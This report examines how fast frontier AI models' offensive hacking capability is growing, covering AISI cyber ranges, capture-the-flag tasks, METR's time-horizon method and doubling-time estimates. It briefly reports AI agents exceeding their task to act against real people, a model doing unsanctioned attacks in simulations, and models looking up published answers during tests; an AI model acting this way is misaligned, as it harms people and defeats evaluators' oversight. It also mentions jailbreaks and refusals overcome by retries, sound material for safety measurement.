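# How fast the offensive cyber capability of frontier AI models is growing, and what drives it

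## Offensive cyber capability and how it is tested

The offensive cyber capability of an AI model is its ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured it since November 2023 in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models of late 2023 succeeded less than 9% of the time at tasks suited to someone in the first years of a security career. Three years later, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models working without human help took over a simulated company network that had strong security controls, using attack routes its builders had not planted.

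This report examines how fast the offensive cyber capability of frontier AI models has grown, whether that growth is exponential, and how much private investment and competition between the United States and China contribute to it. Any answer depends on tests, which require models to do quite different things.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion into a company's network is a chain of steps. Security specialists have several schemes for dividing the chain, among them the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. AI developers often borrow these schemes when they work out how someone might misuse a model, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

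The chain has five stages. During reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target, such as which machines face the internet and what software they run. Initial access is the first foothold inside, perhaps through a flaw in a website or an employee's stolen password. That foothold usually carries few rights, so the attacker next raises privileges from an ordinary user's to an administrator's. The attacker then moves between machines, which specialists call lateral movement. The chain ends when the attacker reaches the objective, which may be to copy data, encrypt files, or control the whole network.

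Evaluators test models on most of this chain, though unevenly. They use short exercises to test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses, and some developers also run phishing simulations, in which a model tries to persuade a person to open a malicious file. To test the later stages, evaluators need a simulated network. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of cyber tests for AI systems, includes networks on which a model must carry out reconnaissance, exploitation, privilege escalation and lateral movement in one campaign.

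Current tests cover initial access poorly. AISI's simulated networks start the model after an attacker has already got in, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. In the December 2026 test, a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Leaving out initial access matters because the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, which ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* lists as attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services. Web exploitation exercises are relevant to the first of these. Phishing and stolen accounts depend on people,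 and the simulated networks have no staff to deceive.

### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it has to work as an agent, which means repeatedly running a command, reading the result and choosing the next step. Software called a scaffold makes this possible by giving the model tools, memory and instructions.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one such arrangement. The attacking agent works from a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools, and has full rights over that computer. It receives the network address of the entry point, but no map of what lies behind it and no passwords for the target. It must discover everything else by repeatedly observing, planning and acting.

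A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. When AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model. Developers have no common standard for tuning scaffolds, so scores from two companies may not be comparable even if both ran the same exercise.

A model's score also depends on its token budget, the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it may use in one attempt. The budget limits how long the agent can keep trying. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each short task and up to 100 million for a run on a simulated network. AISI keeps the lower limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate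 their time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes with a stated probability). With this limit, a model scores lower than it could with more tokens.

The agent looks for a vulnerability, which is a weakness in software. An exploit is a working method of using that weakness. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* treats finding a vulnerability, building an exploit for it and using the exploit to gain access as separate skills, and a model that has one of them may lack the next. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no update exists to fix it. Nearly every company in the Frontier Model Forum counts the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major sign of danger in its safety framework, because a model that finds them no longer depends on weaknesses that others have already published.

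### Self-contained tasks

AISI's first cyber tests, in 2023, were questions in a chat window. As models improved, AISI moved on to capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking exercises in which the model must recover a hidden string, the flag. The model may have to break flawed cryptography, work out what a compiled program does, or get into a badly built web application. The flag makes marking automatic, so an evaluator can run dozens of tasks several times on every new model. CTFs yield more data points than any other kind of test, so measurements of growth over time rely on them.

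AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. The last column shows how many tasks at each level are in the 70-task set AISI uses for comparisons with older models; the full suite has 96.

| Level | Experience | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical background, little or no security knowledge | Data analyst, engineer | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | Opportunistic criminal, less-skilled hacker for hire | 25 |
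| Practitioner | 3–10 years | Ransomware developer, security operations analyst | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | Veteran of both offence and defence | 8 |

The summary of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the apprentice level at under one year, but its glossary and AISI's later work use one to three years. The set has only eight expert tasks, so a model's expert score rises by 12.5 percentage points if it goes from always failing one of them to always solving it. The labels describe the tasks, so a model that solves expert tasks is not necessarily equivalent to a human expert. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

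Adding more tasks would not fix some weaknesses of CTFs. Every task has a flag to find, whereas a real attacker often does not know whether a way in exists. Solutions to public exercises circulate online and may have entered a model's training data, so a success could reflect memory. Each task also stands alone. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests for AI, describes a real operation as a sequence of many such tasks, which can take an expert weeks or months. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that task-only tests underestimate operational risk, but for models that fail in this way, a high score on separate tasks would seem to overstate what they could do in a real operation.

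### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must complete many linked steps. One of AISI's ranges has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. To succeed, a model has to keep track of a plan, use what it learns on one machine on the next, and recover from dead ends. Completing a range is therefore better evidence of autonomous attack capability than solving any number of capture-the-flag challenges.

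When a model stalls partway through a cyber range, AISI cannot tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. Ranges also take months to build, so there are few of them, and AISI treats comparisons between models on ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its larger set of short tasks.

The more serious objection is that most ranges have had no defenders. After a model completed one of AISI's ranges for the first time in April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. A human intruder who took such actions in a well-run company would risk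 early discovery.

Range designers have begun to close this gap. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (recording hosted by FAR.AI) describes the institute's plan to build defensive tools into its ranges, and the experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* include a second agent that defends the network. The range in AISI's December 2026 test ran automated protection software on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He added that the result offered no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

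### Real software and real incidents

Evidence from outside the laboratory doesn't have the artificiality of a test. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, no examiner planted it there. A successful attack in which criminals or spies used a model has worked against a real organisation, with whatever defences it had.

But nobody controls the conditions of real attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from drafting an email to running most of the operation. Most failed attempts go unseen, as do successful ones that the victim never notices, so there is no way to calculate a success rate. Incidents can show that something has happened at least once, but they are a poor way to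 measure how fast a capability is growing.

### Capability, inclination, uplift and harm

Four different things go by the name of "AI cyber risk", and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

Capability is what a model can do when someone directs it to. In the April 2026 tests, for example, AISI explicitly told the model to attack and gave it network access. Nearly all the cyber growth figures measure capability in this sense.

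Inclination is what a model tends to do without such an instruction. High capability does not show that a model is inclined to attack. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score on tests of self-replication, another dangerous ability, would not mean that a model would attempt it spontaneously. During a cyber evaluation that AISI reported in August 2026, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls before it resumed most of its work. A separate AISI evaluation of inclination, published in September, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

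Uplift is the help a model gives a human attacker. Researchers measure it with controlled trials, in which some participants work with a model and others with ordinary resources such as a search engine. The result depends on the users as much as on the model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes CTFs that remained very difficult for novices, and even for technical people, with eight hours and a chatbot running an August 2025 frontier model. According to RAND, people without security expertise can now solve all of them with agents. RAND also points out that such tests leave out the help defenders get from the same models. Autonomous results are weak evidence about uplift in either direction, and AISI did not measure uplift in the December range test.

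Harm is what actually happens to victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks it into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each of them attacks, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does. If the factors were independent, expected harm would be their product:

expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

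A more capable model could raise any of the four factors, for instance by making attacks cheap enough for more people to try. Better defences could lower the probability of success over the same period. The method therefore starts with an estimate of each factor with little or no use of AI, then adjusts it as far as scores on cyber benchmarks justify. The adjustment is the uncertain step, because doubling a benchmark score need not double any of the factors.

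Counts of real attacks do not isolate the effect of AI either. ITPro reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 of the incidents as nationally significant, but these totals include attacks made with and without AI. To turn a range result into a real attack, an attacker also has to deal with the developer's safeguards and monitoring, obtain initial access, and avoid or outpace the target's security team, according to AISI researchers quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

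### Why many tests run with cyber safeguards off

Companies that sell frontier models train them to refuse harmful cyber requests, run classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and monitor accounts for misuse. Many capability tests are run without these safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model before adding any safety measures to find its maximum capability, then again with safeguards in place to see how much they reduce it, and once more close to release.

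The first of those measurements requires a model that attempts the tasks, because a refusal counts as a failure. Otherwise, a chart of scores over time would mix changes in skill with changes in company policy. The score without safeguards also matters because safeguards can fail. In its testing up to late 2025, AISI found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it examined. Users can remove much of the protection from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

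Safeguards still slow attackers down. AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later, although that comparison concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than most other kinds. So a result with safeguards off overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the public version of a model, though it can still understate what the model can do. AISI called its December 2026 results "a floor, not a ceiling", and better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all have improved them.

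## How a time horizon is calculated

A time horizon expresses a model's performance as a length of human work, so it can keep rising as long as evaluators have longer tasks to set. A success rate on a fixed set of tasks is a poor measure of growth over several years, because it can barely rise once models solve nearly all the tasks and can't be compared directly with the rate on a different set.

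The method comes from METR, a research non-profit. Richard Ngo proposed a similar idea in 2023, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made it measurable in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They tested 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, which took people from one second to 30 hours. AISI and others have since applied the method to hacking.

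### Fitting the curve

The evaluator first assigns each task a human completion time, t. METR times skilled people as they attempt the task and sets t to the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts would dominate an ordinary average.

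Each model then attempts every task several times (eight in the original study), and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the evaluator sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. If one plots a model's success rate against the logarithm of t, the points fall roughly along a descending S-shaped curve, which METR describes with a logistic function:

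p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task of length t. Each model has its own h and β, estimated as the pair of values that makes its observed successes and failures most probable. Similar tasks get less weight in this estimate, so a task from a family of four counts half as much as a task with no similar ones.

When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of length matter, so going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from two hours to four.

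The formula is a variant of item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. METR instead uses the time a task takes humans as its measure of difficulty, so the result is in minutes. The method therefore depends heavily on human time being a good guide to how hard a task is for models.

### The 80% horizon

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

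exp(−β(ln h − ln t)) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4

β(ln h − ln t) = ln 4

t = h · exp(−ln 4/β)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 180 minutes and a slope β of 0.7. Its 80% horizon is then 180 × exp(−(ln 4)/0.7) = 180 × 0.138, or about 25 minutes. The same curve gives a success rate of 68% on one-hour tasks and 33% on eight-hour tasks. With a steeper slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 45 minutes.

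The gap in the illustration is a little wider than the one METR found. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

The 50% and 80% horizons are read from the same fitted logistic curve. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit the top and the middle independently. In *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results*, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A steep logistic curve implies near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on those tasks make the fitted curve shallower. For a model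 near the upper end of the task set, a shallower curve raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too high, because METR does not model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. METR's own alternative curves mostly raised the 80% horizons of recent models, by up to a factor of two. These analyses use the same data but disagree even on the direction of the error, so the 80% horizons in minutes deserve little confidence. Their growth rate seems more reliable, since in the original study the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

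### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure growth, the evaluator plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

ln h = a + b × date

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, because the horizon grows by the same factor every month. If b is the slope per month, the horizon doubles every (ln 2)/b months. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

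A shorter doubling time means faster growth, and a difference of a few months compounds quickly. A doubling time of D months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/D) in a year. The table converts METR's figure and four estimates for hacking tasks into yearly growth. Two of the four come from AISI and two from a study by the research firm Lyptus. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the Lyptus study.

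| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | 2.3 times | 5.5 times | Lyptus, hacking, since 2019 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | AISI, hacking, as of November 2025 |
| 6.8 months (207 days) | 3.4 times | 12 times | METR, software, 2019–2025 |
| 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 19 times | Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | AISI, hacking, since late 2024 |

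The slope of the line is more reliable than any point on it. METR (2026), in *Clarifying Limitations of Time Horizon*, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. However, much of the error is common to all models because they face the same tasks. If the set happens to contain unusually easy four-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the line but barely changes its slope.

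Likewise, doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that differ between short and long tasks, however, can distort the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found this when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source software. They converted the annotators' label "under 15 minutes" into an estimate of about 4 minutes, but people who did four of these tasks took 33 minutes on average. The horizons of older models, which could solve only easy tasks, therefore came out too short, and growth looked too fast. The doubling time on that set was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's main set for models from 2024.

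Doublings of the time horizon may also not all represent the same improvement in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the assumed straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. One possible reason difficulty changed so little is that, on METR's tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

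Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that a fast stretch on the chart may partly reflect how horizons are measured. The result comes mainly from software tasks, and hacking tasks may have flat stretches in different places or none.

### Where the human times come from

The most direct way to find out how long a task takes is to time experts doing it, though times vary widely between people. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but experts are expensive and long tasks take them days.

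Task times also depend on what the expert already knows. METR compared outside contractors with its own staff on repairs to METR's code. The contractors were competent programmers but had never seen the code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long. METR's tasks need little background knowledge, so its horizons are best read as the time a capable newcomer would need. That may suit hacking better than office work, since an outside attacker usually starts as a newcomer to the target's network.

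METR left failed human attempts out of its average task times, keeping 286 successful attempts out of about 460 on its main group of tasks. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed much longer often gave up. Counting failures can also distort the results. When METR calculated a time horizon for its human participants the way it does for models, people paid for up to eight hours per task had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours. METR considers that figure artificially low, because its payment scheme rewarded people for abandoning a difficult task and starting another.

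When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, evaluators ask an expert to estimate how long it would take. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR uses expert estimates for 29% of the tasks in its larger set. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which is not much less accurate than a single timed attempt.

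Estimates are concentrated among the long tasks, where the newest models' horizons fall. The largest values in a noisy set of measurements tend to be too high, so some of the tasks with the longest labels are probably shorter than labeled. METR tried to correct for this and found that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 might fall by 25–40%, though it stressed that the correction was uncertain. This error could make recent growth look faster than it was, because it inflates the horizons of the newest models but not those of older ones.

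Hacking has another source of human completion times that software engineering lacks. Capture-the-flag competitions record when the first team solved each challenge, known as the "first blood" time. These records are free, and they show how people performed on the task itself. But each record covers only the fastest of many teams, some of them among the strongest in the world. It also doesn't measure one person's working time, because several members may have split the challenge, or the team may have worked on other challenges first while the clock was running.

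### Peters's hacking study

Sean Peters, a software engineer working at his own expense, used first-blood times in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (July 2025), an early application of METR's method to hacking. He combined five benchmarks so that the tasks would run from seconds to a full day:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human time | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (short terminal commands) | 200 | 1–30 seconds | Peters's own timings and estimates |
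| NL2Bash (turning English into commands) | 162 | 4 seconds–4 minutes | Estimates made with AI assistance |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' challenges) | 100 | 10 seconds–10 minutes | Estimates made with AI assistance |
| NYUCTF (university competitions) | 50 | 2 minutes–6 hours | Estimates made with AI assistance |
| CyBench (international competitions) | 40 | 2 minutes–25 hours | First-blood times |

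Peters ran nine models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fitted the trend to the seven he classed as state of the art. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, or grew about 5.3-fold per year. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of about six minutes, about a tenth of the roughly 60 minutes he cites for METR's software tasks.

That tenfold gap could mean that models were much worse at hacking than at programming. Peters suggested they might be, because an attacker often has to explore for a long time with little feedback, and one wrong step can break an exploit without showing why. But first-blood times would produce a gap even if models were equally good at both. If a typical professional needs four hours for a challenge and the fastest team solves it in one, it is recorded as a one-hour task. A model that solves half of such tasks then gets a horizon of one hour instead of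 four.

When Peters posted the study on the forum LessWrong, a reader commented that first-blood times are not comparable with other human times because they are the fastest in a group, not what a typical expert would need. Peters agreed. He added that he had relied mainly on first-blood times to estimate the lengths of the other competition tasks, so the bias had probably spread beyond CyBench, and he accepted that it could explain much of the gap with METR.

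The concession weakens the six-minute figure far more than the five-month doubling time. If all the times had been too short by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. More likely, the competition tasks' times were too short while those for the terminal commands, which take seconds, were about right. In that case, the study understated the newest models' time horizons, and growth was somewhat faster than Peters measured. If this error caused the whole tenfold gap, the measured trend would omit a little over three doublings in five and a half years, and the true doubling time would be roughly four months.

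Other weaknesses of the study could bias the result in the opposite direction. Solutions to many of the tasks were probably in the models' training data, and Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions until he restricted their network access. He could afford only one attempt per task, with at most 25 tool calls on the harder challenges. He attributes the surprising first place of o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to chance. Peters said in November 2025 that he and a collaborator, Jack Payne, planned to extend the work with three to five attempts per task, vulnerabilities from real software, and time estimates from a paid security professional. The later Lyptus study involved ten security professionals.

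### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a three-hour horizon measure how long people take to do a task, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Long tasks in METR's sense are those where each step depends on earlier ones, such as repairing a complex system in which every fix exposes a new fault.

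A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of solving each task of that length. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model on one task should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83% did. Many failures are specific to the task, so an attacker gains much less from running the model again than they would if the attempts were independent.

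A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. The choice of tasks matters even within one field. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. AISI similarly says that its estimate of a 16-minute 80% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies only to its test setup, which has a low token limit, and to hacking tasks like those in its set.

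The usefulness of a given horizon depends on the consequences of failure. METR warns that some work is worth handing to a model only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. Some attackers can manage with a far lower success rate. A criminal who can try the same method on hundreds of companies may profit from a model that usually fails, but a spy with a single target may lose the only chance if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

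## Growth on self-contained hacking tasks

AISI reports that frontier models' success rate on its apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years in security, rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every leading model was solving all of AISI's basic tasks by February 2026 at the latest, so scores on them could not rise further.

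### Success rates on private tasks

One can turn a rise in a success rate into a rough growth rate. On the logistic curve used for time horizons, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β the slope. If the tasks stay the same, then:

odds after / odds before = (h after / h before)^β

Going from 9% to 50% raises the odds about tenfold, from roughly 1:10 to 1:1. With the slopes of about 0.8 to 1 found on METR's software tasks, the horizon would have grown 10-fold to 18-fold in two years, doubling every six to seven months. This is only a plausibility check because the slope for hacking tasks may differ, but the result is close to AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months.

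Progress on the hardest tasks started later. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to a small group, succeeded on 73% of attempts at these tasks. These runs had a budget of up to 50 million tokens, 20 times the limit on the easier tasks, so the apprentice and expert scores are not directly comparable.

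AISI's later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put that model at 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, a different figure for Mythos Preview than before, according to The Decoder. Both evaluations report that Mythos Preview completed the same simulated network in three of ten attempts, so they probably describe the same version of the model.

The gap between 73% and 68.6% may be only five runs. The same evaluation gave GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. All four of its scores correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, as 21 tasks with five runs each would produce. If that was the setup, 68.6% is 72 successes and 73% is 77. One altered task that the model used to solve every time and now always fails would explain the gap. Chance variation in a new set of runs would also explain it, because the standard error of such a score can be as high as 4.5 percentage points.

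GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview amounts to three attempts, well within the margin of error. Both models led GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 by at least 16 points, a gap much less likely to be due to chance.

Irregular, which builds cyber tests, found an even sharper rise on its own tasks. In its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, scores on the easy and medium tiers climb steadily over 18 months, while scores on the hard tier stay near zero until mid-2025 and then reach roughly 60% by late autumn. The hard tasks require a model to combine several vulnerabilities, work out an undocumented protocol or break unfamiliar cryptography. Irregular keeps its tasks private, so models have had little chance to memorise solutions.

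If "near zero" means 5%, the formula above implies that the horizon doubled about once a month, several times faster than in the main horizon studies. Better models therefore probably don't explain all of the rise. Each point on Irregular's curve averages the leading models at the time, run with whatever scaffold the company was then using, and Irregular attributes the jump to better scaffolds, tools and training data as well as better reasoning. These results are also not fully independent of AISI's, because Irregular helped build AISI's advanced tasks.

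The jump on single tasks also did not immediately carry over to longer operations. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from February 2026, did well on separate tasks but completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, which require a model to combine many such tasks.

### Public benchmarks

Outsiders can check scores on public benchmarks more easily, but the solutions may be in the models' training data. Cybench, one of the most widely used, has 40 professional-level challenges from four hacking competitions. Irregular reports that scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most models still below 25% in late 2024. These figures include downward corrections for some older models with contaminated training data.

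The same conversion gives a doubling every three to four months on Cybench, which is nearly twice as fast as on AISI's apprentice tasks over roughly the same period. Leaked solutions could account for part of the difference. The competitions that Cybench draws on took place in 2024 or earlier, so newer models have had more opportunity to learn the answers.

Cybench scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Mythos Preview essentially saturates both Cybench and a larger benchmark, CyberGym. This means its scores are so close to the highest attainable that further improvement would barely show. The highest attainable score can be below 100% because some tasks have faulty instructions or marking.

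CyberGym contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from real software. The model receives a description of one and must write code that crashes the program. A crash counts only if the same code does not crash the patched version, which is meant to show that the model triggered the right vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74%.

Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum achievable score. It suspects that the true maximum is lower, because the instructions do not make clear that the model must use the flaw described. When any crash counts, frontier models succeed at least 95% of the time, so many of the remaining failures may be crashes that the scoring did not accept.

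Benchmarks also differ in how they score repeated attempts. Cybench scores are average success rates on a single attempt. For its own set of competition challenges, OpenAI reports how often a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt would score 20% by the first method and 93% by the second. Real attempts at the same task are far from independent, so the actual gap is smaller, but the two scores are still not directly comparable.

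Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement by requiring a complete exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each of 16 attacker capabilities. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. The goal is to run arbitrary code, which ExploitGym estimates is possible for only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities. Both benchmarks give the model information about the flaw in advance. Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so the rise in public scores mostly reflects progress in exploiting flaws that someone else has already found.

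### AISI's doubling time

A time horizon combines scores on easy and hard tasks into one measurement. AISI calculates horizons from its own short tasks, with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Its headline figure is the 80% horizon.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon had been doubling every eight months, at both the 50% and the 80% threshold. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but part of it could come from the starting date. If the November fit included more models from before late 2024, slower growth in the earlier years would have made its estimated doubling time longer.

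Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes. If that was typical of the frontier at the time, doubling every eight months would have raised the horizon to about 28 minutes by April 2026, and doubling every 4.7 months to about 40 minutes. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or longer, on every attempt, within the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

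AISI cannot say precisely how far the two models are above the trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and fitting a curve to find where a model's success rate starts to fall requires failures on long tasks. These two models failed on hardly any, so their error ranges extend very far above the estimates. The sample is also small, with only six tasks and few timed human attempts on them. In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

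The token limit also makes the results harder to interpret, because it holds back newer models more than older ones. In its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI used the same limit and reported success rates on 70 of the tasks.

### The Lyptus study

The other main set of hacking horizons comes from a Lyptus Research study, which extends the one Peters published in July 2025 and replaces its weakest component, the human completion times. Peters's *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, an account of what his grants paid for, describes Lyptus as a non-profit AI safety group in Australia that grew out of the work they funded.

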